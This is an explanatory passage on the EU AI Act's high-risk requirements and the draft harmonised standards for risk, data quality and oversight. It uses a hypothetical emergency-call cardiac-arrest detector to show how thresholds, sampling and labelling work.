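# Technical standards for high-risk AI systems: data quality, error, reliability, record-keeping and human oversight

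## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems and what a standard adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Most other systems are subject to light duties or none. The strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must use good data, reach adequate accuracy, build in logging and make human oversight possible.

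The Act contains almost no numbers or test methods for these requirements. The legislators left those to technical standards, which are documents in which experts agree on how to build, measure or check something.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

Article 6(2) of the Act classifies some systems as high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives examples: software that scores exams, sorts CVs for recruiters, or rates loan applicants. A provider of a system with a listed use can avoid the classification by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before release and register the system.

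Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that is regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and that in principle needs an outside assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this group. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

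A hypothetical system listens to emergency calls and flags suspected cardiac arrests to the dispatcher. It is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. The emergency service handles 200,000 calls a year, and 1 in 100 concerns a true arrest. The system flags 90% of the true arrests (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the other calls unflagged (its specificity). Over a year, it catches 1,800 arrests, misses 200 and raises 3,960 false alarms.

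The provider is the company that develops this system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the emergency service that uses it. Articles 9 to 15 apply mainly to the provider, who must meet their requirements before release. The deployer has fewer duties, including following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

These roles can pass from one organisation to another. If an emergency service bought a general speech-recognition product and turned it into a tool for sorting emergency calls, the service would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must then hand over the relevant documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It is exempt only if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk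 system.

### Seven articles and their open phrases

The requirements for the system itself stand in Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission publishes the consolidated text, with the 2026 amendments, on its AI Act Service Desk. In brief:

- Under *Article 9*, the provider manages risks throughout the system's life until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and tests the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".
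- Under *Article 10*, the provider trains, validates and tests the system on relevant data that are "sufficiently representative" and have as few errors and gaps as possible.
- Under Article 11, the provider writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and allows an authority to check it.
- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", meaning the use, context and conditions for which the provider says the system is meant.
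- Under Article 13, the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly.
- Under *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use.
- Under *Article 15*, the system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider declares the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

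None of these phrases is enough to decide a particular case. The provider of the emergency-call system can meet the duty to declare by stating a sensitivity of 90%, but that doesn't establish whether missing 200 arrests a year is "appropriate". Article 9 refers to a risk that "is judged" acceptable without specifying who judges it. In the first instance, only the provider can make that judgement.

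When a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. This is one of the few numerical requirements in these articles, and it has exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

The vagueness is reasonable because the same sentence on accuracy has to cover an exam scorer, a credit model and a surgical robot, and any figure strict enough for the robot would be far too strict for the exam scorer. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology bodies (the institutes that look after units and measurement), but a better way to measure accuracy would still not show how much accuracy is enough.

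### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since the 1980s, legislators have written the essential requirements of European product law in general terms, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of these bodies writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

For the AI Act the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies; CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. The Commission first made it in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. It replaced that version with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which carries the number C(2025) 3871 and follows the Act's final text. The request covers ten areas:

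1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. logging
4. transparency
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management
10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

Technical documentation gets no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, above all the one on quality management.

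The request does little to define the phrases the Act leaves open. On datasets, logging, transparency and human oversight, it contains little more than an instruction to "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant article. The passage on accuracy is longer but partly circular. It requires the standards to ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is the Act's own phrase, and to require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their own metrics and levels. The passage also clarifies that "accuracy" means the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed. This is often confused with statistical accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, which is only one possible way to measure it.

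The general conditions in the request are stricter. Where applicable, a standard must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance. It must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, not the newest research. Each standard also needs an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. Without that annex, a provider could follow a standard fully and not know which legal duties it had met.

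Most of the standards will be horizontal, applying to all sectors and uses. The Commission allows sector-specific additions but accepts that no standard can address every intended purpose. At a minimum, it wants the standards to offer a range of technical options from which each provider chooses the ones that fit its system. In the annex, the Commission also promises specific requirements for sector rules on accuracy and human oversight, but only the accuracy section contains any, and the human oversight section is two sentences long.

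Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards, the committee's experts come from industry, society and academia and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers but do not draft. The work has run far behind schedule, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about it in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

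JTC 21 may adopt an international standard instead of writing a new one if the text is compatible with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 was already the international standard for AI management systems. However, the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act, so it requested a new standard.

The number of a draft European standard starts with prEN. A prEN has no legal effect and can still change. National standards bodies comment and vote on it, and if they approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it as an EN. The EN gains legal effect only if the Commission reviews it against the Act, finds it satisfactory, and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws.

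From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Instead of the provider having to show that the system complies, the authority has to show that it does not.

An authority can still challenge a system that follows a cited standard, but it has to bring the evidence. It could do so, for example, if the emergency-call system followed a cited standard on accuracy but missed most cardiac arrests when the caller had a strong regional accent. The presumption also applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on logging doesn't help the provider in a dispute about training data.

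Standards bodies normally sell harmonised standards, but these effects make the standards more than private technical documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them, and the Commission notes in its request that members of the public may ask for access to the AI standards on that ground.

### Working without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The Act's duties bind every provider, and following a standard is one way to meet them. A provider that does not follow one must decide for itself what each open-ended phrase in the Act means for its system, set a limit for each risk or error rate before testing, run the tests, and explain all of this in the technical documentation well enough for an outsider to check it.

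The provider of the emergency-call system therefore has to argue why 90% is enough. It might compare that figure with the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognise unaided, or with what competing systems achieve. It can also draw on international standards, European drafts and medical guidance. All of these may persuade an assessor, but none gives the system a presumption of conformity.

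Where suitable standards are missing, Article 41 allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". Providers who follow them get the same presumption of conformity. Those who don't must justify their own solution as at least equivalent, which makes common specifications harder to ignore than a standard. For some products, whether the provider may assess the system itself or must bring in an outside body also depends on whether standards or common specifications exist.

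### The standards and their stages

By early December 2026 one standard in the series, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It covers the quality management system, meaning the organisation and procedures through which a provider controls its own work. It was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. Between adoption and 14 October, a provider that followed every clause of the standard gained no presumption of conformity.

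EN 18286 changes much less about the questions in Articles 9 to 15 than about a provider's paperwork, because a well-run company can still build a system that misses too many arrests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that "This standard changes everything", which may be close to true for the paperwork.

The table lists EN 18286 and the standards on risk, data, logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness. The draft stages come from the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal. A draft can change stage within months, so a provider who relies on one should check its current stage in the CEN-CENELEC project database.

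| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Harmonised standard, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft (July 2026) |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft (July 2026) |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10(2)(f) and (g) | Draft (July 2026) |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft (July 2026) |
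| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft (July 2026) |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft (July 2026) |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15(1) and (3) | In preparation; not among the major drafts in the July 2026 list |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | In preparation; not among the major drafts in the July 2026 list |

Judging by its title, the draft standard prEN 18283 appears to match points (f) and (g) of Article 10, which require providers to examine their data for bias and to correct it.

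Older documents describe only two parts of prEN 18229. Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. A 2025 reference to "prEN 18229-2" therefore probably means the part on accuracy and robustness, but in the July 2026 list the same number means the part on transparency.

JTC 21 is also drafting prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18285 on conformity assessment and prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems. A guide to how the standards fit together is under way too. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity.

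### When the requirements apply

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product (Annex I). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus postponed both. In the recitals, the legislators give late standards as a main reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

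The emergency-call system falls under Annex III, so the high-risk requirements apply to it from 2 December 2027. It might also count as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment, in which case it would fall under Annex I too. For systems covered by both annexes, the amended Act requires the assessment procedure in the product law, which here is the law on medical devices. The Act doesn't say which annex's date applies to such systems, but on a literal reading the earlier date is binding.

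The requirements apply to systems already on the market only if the provider significantly changes their design after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before that date, so the provider may go on selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. An emergency service is usually a public authority, so a call-listening system that reached the market in 2026 could run unchanged for almost four years before it had to comply.

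The legislators moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For the other regulated products, the Commission must now request standards that help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the product law. These standards are to build on the AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, of which EN 18286 is so far the only one.

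## Stating the intended purpose and the acceptable level of risk

Before any testing, the provider has to write down what the system is for and how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can judge an error rate without knowing both. The emergency-call system misses one cardiac arrest in ten. That may be a good result if it supports a dispatcher who would miss more alone. If the system replaced the dispatcher's judgement, the same miss rate would mean 200 cardiac arrests a year that nobody notices.

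### The intended purpose

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its definition of intended purpose from the Act. The purpose is what the provider specifies in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, as well as in sales materials and statements. If the provider promises in a brochure that the emergency-call system works in any language, it has to show that the system does.

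A more careful provider might describe the system like this. The software listens to live emergency calls and estimates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passes a fixed alert threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. A trained dispatcher handles every call, decides whether to act on the alert, and can recognise an arrest without one. The software never sends an ambulance itself. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested a real system of this kind at Copenhagen's emergency service in 2018 and 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021).

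The same description helps to decide whether the system is also a medical device, because under EU law that depends partly on the purpose the manufacturer gives the product. Software that helps to recognise a life-threatening condition in a particular patient may well qualify. In that case, Article 9 of the AI Act, in the text the European Commission publishes, allows the provider to combine the Act's risk management procedures with those that medical device law already requires.

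A narrow purpose makes good results easier to get. For example, the provider could exclude calls with background noise and report a higher sensitivity on the rest. But an emergency service can't exclude those calls. Article 9 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be unintentional under the draft standard. Any provider could foresee a dispatcher misusing the system by taking the absence of an alert as proof that there is no arrest.

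### From a hazard to the remaining risk

JTC 21 submitted prEN 18228 to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The German standards body, DIN, lists a public comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026 on its page about the draft (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The final wording may differ.

The draft applies the methods of product safety to AI. It starts from a hazard, a potential source of harm. For the emergency-call system, one hazard is that it fails to flag a cardiac arrest. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, for example when a patient is in arrest and the dispatcher is waiting for an alert. The harm is the patient's death or brain damage if the caller starts chest compressions too late.

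Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *AI Risk Management* includes the possibility of avoiding the harm in that probability, so it differs from the system's error rate. Suppose that dispatchers recognise 77.5% of arrests on their own, as Blomberg and colleagues found in Copenhagen. Without any system, they would miss 450 of the 2,000 arrests a year. With it, they would still catch 155 of the 200 arrests that the system misses, leaving 45, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the system's and they listen as carefully as before. The real number would probably be higher, because a call that is hard for the system to classify is likely to be hard for a person too.

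Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability" is ambiguous until someone defines the event. The probability that the emergency-call system misses a cardiac arrest is 10% per arrest, 0.1% per call and close to 100% per week. All three figures are correct, but a provider that wants its system to look safe will prefer the per-call figure.

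Once the provider has estimated a risk and found it too high, it has to reduce it. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German association for electrical engineering, gives the order in which the standard ranks the measures:

1. Make the design itself safer, for example by training the model on more calls in which the patient is still gasping.
2. Add protective measures, such as a warning on the screen when the audio is too poor to analyse. Human oversight is partly a measure of this kind.
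3. Inform and train the users, for example by telling dispatchers that a missing alert does not rule out an arrest.

Information comes last because it works only if people read it, remember it and act on it under pressure. VDE considers this order an addition by the standard because, in its view, Article 9 sets no priorities. That seems too strong, since Article 9 reserves protective measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated", which already puts design first.

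The Act is less clear about when a provider may stop reducing risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the effect of the same phrase in medical device law. In 2010 the Commission objected to a device standard that let manufacturers weigh safety against cost. The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew how far to reduce risks, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The final Act instead requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and lawyers disagree about whether this allows providers to consider cost.

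The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk. The provider has to judge it first for each hazard and then for the whole system, because several small risks can add up to a large one. A measure against one hazard can also make another worse. If the provider lowers the alert threshold, the system will catch more cardiac arrests but also raise more false alarms, and each false alarm can tie up an ambulance that someone else needs. In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have sent out 2.7% more ambulances if they had obeyed every alert.

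### Limits that come before the results

To judge the residual risk, the provider needs an acceptance criterion, a limit that the risk or error rate must meet before release. The draft standard requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A criterion is objective if two people looking at the same test results would agree on whether the system meets it, as they would with "at least 85% sensitivity" but not with "good sensitivity". A minimum of 40% would also be objective, but far too low.

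The draft makes the provider's management responsible for the policy behind the criteria and describes consulting affected people as useful when setting those criteria. It defines acceptable risk as a level that people accept "based on the current values of society", so a company whose software detects cardiac arrests has to judge what those values imply about missed cases.

If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a provider that follows it would gain a presumption of conformity for its process, but the number the provider chose would probably remain open to challenge.

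Article 9 also requires the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" for testing to be "prior defined". The Act doesn't define these terms, but a reasonable reading is that the provider decides in advance what to measure and what error rate would count as a failure.

A provider who has seen the results can almost always find a limit that the system meets. If the test shows a sensitivity of 83%, a limit of 80% will seem sensible. Repeating the test also makes a pass more likely. Suppose that a system's true sensitivity is 84% and the limit is a measured sensitivity of 85%. On a test with 500 arrests, the system would pass by luck about 30% of the time. A provider who ran five such tests and reported only the best would pass more than 80% of the time.

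The provider also has to define the metric, including the deadline for an alert, before it knows which deadline gives the best result. A system that must flag a cardiac arrest within the first minute will have a lower sensitivity than one that may do so at any time before the caller hangs up. In the Copenhagen trial, the alerts came on average about 1.4 minutes into the call.

An assessor can check all this only through dated documents, because Article 9 does not require the provider to submit its limits to anyone before the test. The draft standard places the test plan in the risk management file, which holds the records on risk. An assessor should check that the plan is older than the results and look for any tests that the provider ran but left out.

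### Where a limit can come from

Human performance is the most natural comparison. The dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised 77.5% of arrests. According to *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, call handlers in England recognised 72.8% (uncertainty range 65.8% to 79.1%). These figures are close, but a review of studies from many services, *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017), found rates from 14.1% to 96.9%, with a median of 73.9%. With a range this wide, a provider could justify almost any limit by choosing which dispatchers to use for comparison.

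People and machines also make different errors. In Copenhagen the software had a higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%) but a lower specificity (97.4% against 99.6%). Whether it was better depends on how many more false alarms are acceptable for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. Since the software only advises, a high sensitivity is of little use if the dispatcher would recognise the same arrests anyway.

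The provider could instead require its system to be at least as good as an existing one. The emergency-call system would pass easily, as its 90% and 98% beat the Copenhagen software on both measures, but the figures come from different callers and possibly from different definitions of an arrest. The Copenhagen researchers, for example, left out arrests that ambulance crews witnessed. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same calls, which is possible only if the competitor agrees. A new kind of product may have no competitor.

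"State of the art" means accepted good practice, which is less demanding than the term sounds. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the term so vague that it is almost circular, since standards are supposed to reflect good practice and also help to determine it. Good practice can also get worse. They mention that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to avoid falling behind OpenAI. But good practice can also improve quickly, so a limit based on a trial from 2019 may be far below what a system built in 2026 can do.

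An absolute limit avoids these comparisons. For example, the provider could decide that the system may miss no more than 100 cardiac arrests a year. But the same software would pass in a small town and fail in a large city, because the city has more arrests. A limit on the rate solves that problem, but someone still has to justify the rate. A limit that is too strict can also do harm. A required sensitivity of 95% would keep the emergency-call system off the market, even in places where dispatchers alone miss a quarter of all arrests.

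None of these methods is good enough alone. A provider's best option is probably to use human performance and existing systems as a floor, and explain why the limit isn't higher.

### Who should set the limit

An obvious objection is that the company that profits from releasing the system also decides how safe it has to be. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that commercial providers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in favour of lower costs. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers pick the calculation method that makes their system look less risky. The European Commission once called the choice of an acceptable risk level "an eminently political responsibility".

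No single threshold suits every use. That is a good reason to leave thresholds out of a standard that covers both exam scoring and surgery, but not to leave the choice to the provider. A health authority could set a minimum sensitivity just for software that detects cardiac arrest. An emergency service could also write one into its contract when it buys the system, and it would know how well its own dispatchers perform.

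Fixed limits also have drawbacks. An authority would need good data on each use, and a limit that made sense in 2026 could be outdated by 2028. Providers also tend to aim for the minimum once there is one. Fixed limits seem justified despite these drawbacks for uses where a mistake can kill and several services already publish their results. For a new use with no track record, the provider may be the only one who knows enough to propose a limit, and the best safeguard is to make it publish its reasons.

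Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because their members come mainly from industry. They want regulators to guide these judgements and affected groups to take part in them, though many civil society organisations lack the money to join in standards work.

### Why fundamental rights resist a probability scale

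The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The draft standard treats all three the same way by counting "interference with fundamental rights" as a form of harm. This goes far beyond traditional product safety, and the method doesn't suit fundamental rights well.

One difficulty is that an interference can occur without causing damage. In the draft's example, someone who accesses another person's information without consent interferes with their privacy even if no harm follows. The emergency-call system analyses the voice and medical details of every caller. If that is an interference, it happens on all 200,000 calls, so its probability is 100% and a better model would not reduce it. A court would ask whether the interference has a legal basis and whether it goes further than necessary, and neither question depends on a probability.

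Severity is no easier to measure, because no common unit exists for comparing a loss of privacy with a late ambulance. The draft notes that severity need not be a number. It also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances. It makes no sense to set an acceptable rate of violations for such a right.

An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 arrests involve callers with a strong foreign accent, and that the system flags 140 of these and 1,660 of the other 1,800. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it misses 30% of the arrests in the first group and 8% in the second. Good results for most callers do not make up for possible discrimination against a minority.

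Some lawyers would therefore keep rights out of these standards. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues that providers and deployers should assess the impact on rights using guidance from public authorities rather than formal standards. Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic, and think numbers can inform the legal weighing of rights against a system's purpose, as long as severity comes first.

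JTC 21 has kept rights in the draft and added an annex on how to set criteria for them, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements. Providers will need this guidance, since the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found in interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

For many rights, a yes-or-no condition is more useful than a probability. For example, the provider of the emergency-call system could commit to never using the recordings for advertising. An assessor can check that without rating the severity of a privacy breach from one to five. Unequal error rates are an exception, because the provider can measure them and set a limit on the gap.

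### The criterion for the emergency-call system

Before testing, the provider of the emergency-call system sets the acceptance criterion that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%. The confidence interval is a range around the measured figure that allows for chance variation in a limited test.

The 85% limit is well above what dispatchers achieved in Copenhagen and England, and equals the measured sensitivity of the Copenhagen software. A system that only just met it would miss 300 cardiac arrests a year. An emergency service whose dispatchers already recognise 95% of arrests could reasonably find that too many, and should compare the limit with its own records before buying.

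Sensitivity also can't be the only criterion, because a system that flagged every call would reach 100%. The provider needs a limit on falsealarms too, and another on how far sensitivity for any group of callers may fall below the average.

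## Showing that the data are good enough

The provider of the emergency-call system has set a minimum sensitivity of 85%. To show that the system meets it, the provider plays recorded calls to the software and compares the alerts with what happened to the patients. The result depends on the recordings as much as on the software. If the recordings leave out callers who are hard to understand, or include calls used in training, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and no one could tell this from the figure alone.

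### What Article 10 asks for

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training, validation and testing data for a system. Developers fit the model to training data, tune it with validation data, and keep testing data for an independent evaluation before release. Article 3 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines these terms. All three kinds of data must be "relevant", "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ...".

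The words "to the best extent possible" apply only to errors and gaps. A provider can excuse a few wrong labels by showing how hard it tried to avoid them, but it can't excuse data from the wrong population that way. The European Commission's summary above the article omits these words and describes the requirement as data "free of errors". That standard is stricter than the law, and no provider could meet it for 200,000 phone calls.

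The requirement includes the labels, according to recital 67 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A reference label is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores an output. In the emergency-call system, the label records whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

The provider can check each phrase once it has tied the phrase to the intended purpose:

| Wording in Article 10 | What to check in the emergency-call data |
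|---|---|
| Relevant | The recordings are real emergency calls with telephone sound, and the system hears only what it would hear in use |
| Sufficiently representative | Each important group of callers and each calling condition includes enough arrests to measure sensitivity |
| Free of errors | A second check against ambulance and hospital records overturns few labels |
| Complete | Few calls are missing or lack a known outcome, and the provider knows why |
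| Suited to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | The calls come from the kinds of regions and services that will use the system |

"Few" and "enough" still need numbers.

### What the standards measure and leave open

The draft European standard for these questions is prEN 18284. It defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. These four criteria closely follow the wording of the Act.

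James Davenport, who convenes the working group drafting the standard, outlined its chapters in June 2025. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) describes a draft that deals separately with raw data and the labels people add to them, and follows a dataset from planning through release and maintenance to retirement. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the group was still adjusting the text in February 2026 and hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June.

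A provider who can't wait can use the published international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* describes part 2, which contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting the results. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and part 4 describes a common process for organisations of any size. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities announced in November 2026 that European bodies had adopted part 4. However, part 4 gives no presumption of conformity without a citation in the Official Journal.

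National and European bodies have also published practical tools. Heise's *Data quality* describes Quaidal, a catalogue from the German cybersecurity agency BSI that turns aspects such as relevance, accuracy and completeness into concrete steps. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published 18 metrics for data quality in 2026. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests on real datasets found both privacy risks and gender bias. Metrics can therefore expose faults that a provider might otherwise miss, but the provider still has to decide how serious they are.

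Whether missing data make a dataset unsuitable can depend on which records are affected, as well as how many. Suppose that 3% of the emergency calls lack a known outcome. If a computer failure deleted those records at random, the gap hardly matters. But the gap may also consist of calls for which the dispatcher sent no ambulance, so no crew examined the patient. Some of those patients may have been in cardiac arrest, and these are the cases in which the service most needed an alert.

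A horizontal standard can't set a general limit for missing data, but it can require the provider to set one before testing and to investigate why the records are missing. *Standardised bias?* objects that the Act leaves difficult value judgements about bias to standards bodies. For data quality in general, those bodies will probably leave much of the judgement to the provider.

### Choosing the calls

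The provider starts by defining the population, which here means all the calls the system will process when used for its intended purpose. That includes calls from children, calls on bad lines and calls from people who aren't in the same room as the patient. The provider then needs a complete list of calls over a suitable period, preferably a full year, because holidays and flu seasons change who calls and why. If the provider uses only recordings that a hospital kept for teaching, it will probably get unusually clear cases.

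A random sample of 20,000 calls from that list would have the right proportions but include only about 200 true arrests. The provider can save work by taking all known arrests and a random sample of the other calls. This is a valid way to measure sensitivity and specificity, as long as the register of arrests is complete. But arrests are then far more common in the test than in real life, so the provider can't read the share of correct alerts directly from the results.

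A dataset can match the population perfectly and still contain too few cases to judge how well the system works for a small group. Suppose that 5% of callers speak a second language on the phone. In the random sample of 20,000 calls, about 10 of the 200 arrests would be in their calls. If the system flags 9 of those 10, its true sensitivity for these callers could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

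To narrow the range, the provider might aim for 200 arrests in the group. If the system flagged 180 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 93%. Second-language speakers make about 10,000 of the service's calls each year, and at the usual rate these include 100 arrests, so collecting 200 would take two years of all their calls. If the group consisted of ten equally common languages and the provider wanted 200 arrests for each, it would take 20 years.

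The provider can shorten the wait by pooling calls from several services. Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements even if no single dataset does. Four services of the same size would supply the 200 arrests in six months. The pooled calls would also reflect differences in equipment and in the questions dispatchers ask. These differences are useful if the system will be used in all four places, but they can distort the result if it will be used in only one.

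Actors or artificial voices could supply more calls in rare languages. Such recordings are useful for training and can reveal gross failures, but they are weak evidence that the system works for real callers, because an actor who knows the script speaks differently from someone who has just found a relative on the floor.

A standard could help by basing the minimum number of cases on the precision the claim needs. A fixed minimum size for the whole dataset would be much less useful, because a million calls may contain almost nobody from a particular group. The provider would still have to decide which groups matter. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, starts from the categories in the EU Charter's ban on discrimination.

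### Deciding what counts as an arrest

Someone then has to label each call, preferably using ambulance and hospital records, which describe the patient's condition and not just the sound of the call. Experienced dispatchers could label the recordings by listening to them, but they will miss some cardiac arrests that are hard to hear, and the system may miss the same ones. The test would then count the system's failure to flag those arrests as correct.

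The provider also has to interpret the records. If a patient goes into arrest after the call ends, the crew will report an arrest even though there was none for the system to detect during the call. Article 10 requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure. One such assumption could be that a call counts as an arrest only if the patient's heart had stopped before the caller hung up.

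Where the records are unclear, two people should label the calls independently. Suppose two labellers each mark 10 of 1,000 calls as arrests and agree on four of them. Each has marked six calls that the other has not, so they disagree on 12 calls and their raw agreement is 98.8%. But almost all of that agreement comes from calls that are obviously about something else, such as a broken ankle. Of the 16 calls that at least one of them marked as an arrest, they agreed on only a quarter.

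Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If each labeller marked 1% of calls at random, both would mark the same call 0.01% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 98.01% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 98.02%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond that level by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.988 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With a kappa of 0.39, the labellers probably disagree about what counts as an arrest, so the provider should improve the instructions before labelling more calls.

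Kappa is also easy to misread. If the same two people each marked half of 1,000 calls as arrests and again disagreed on 12, raw agreement would still be 98.8%, but kappa would rise to about 0.98. A provider could therefore improve its kappa by choosing a sample with more arrests. A standard that set a minimum kappa would also have to specify the mix of calls, or require providers to report how many arrests the labellers agreed on. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people who follow the same bad instructions will make the same mistakes.

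### How a few wrong labels change the result

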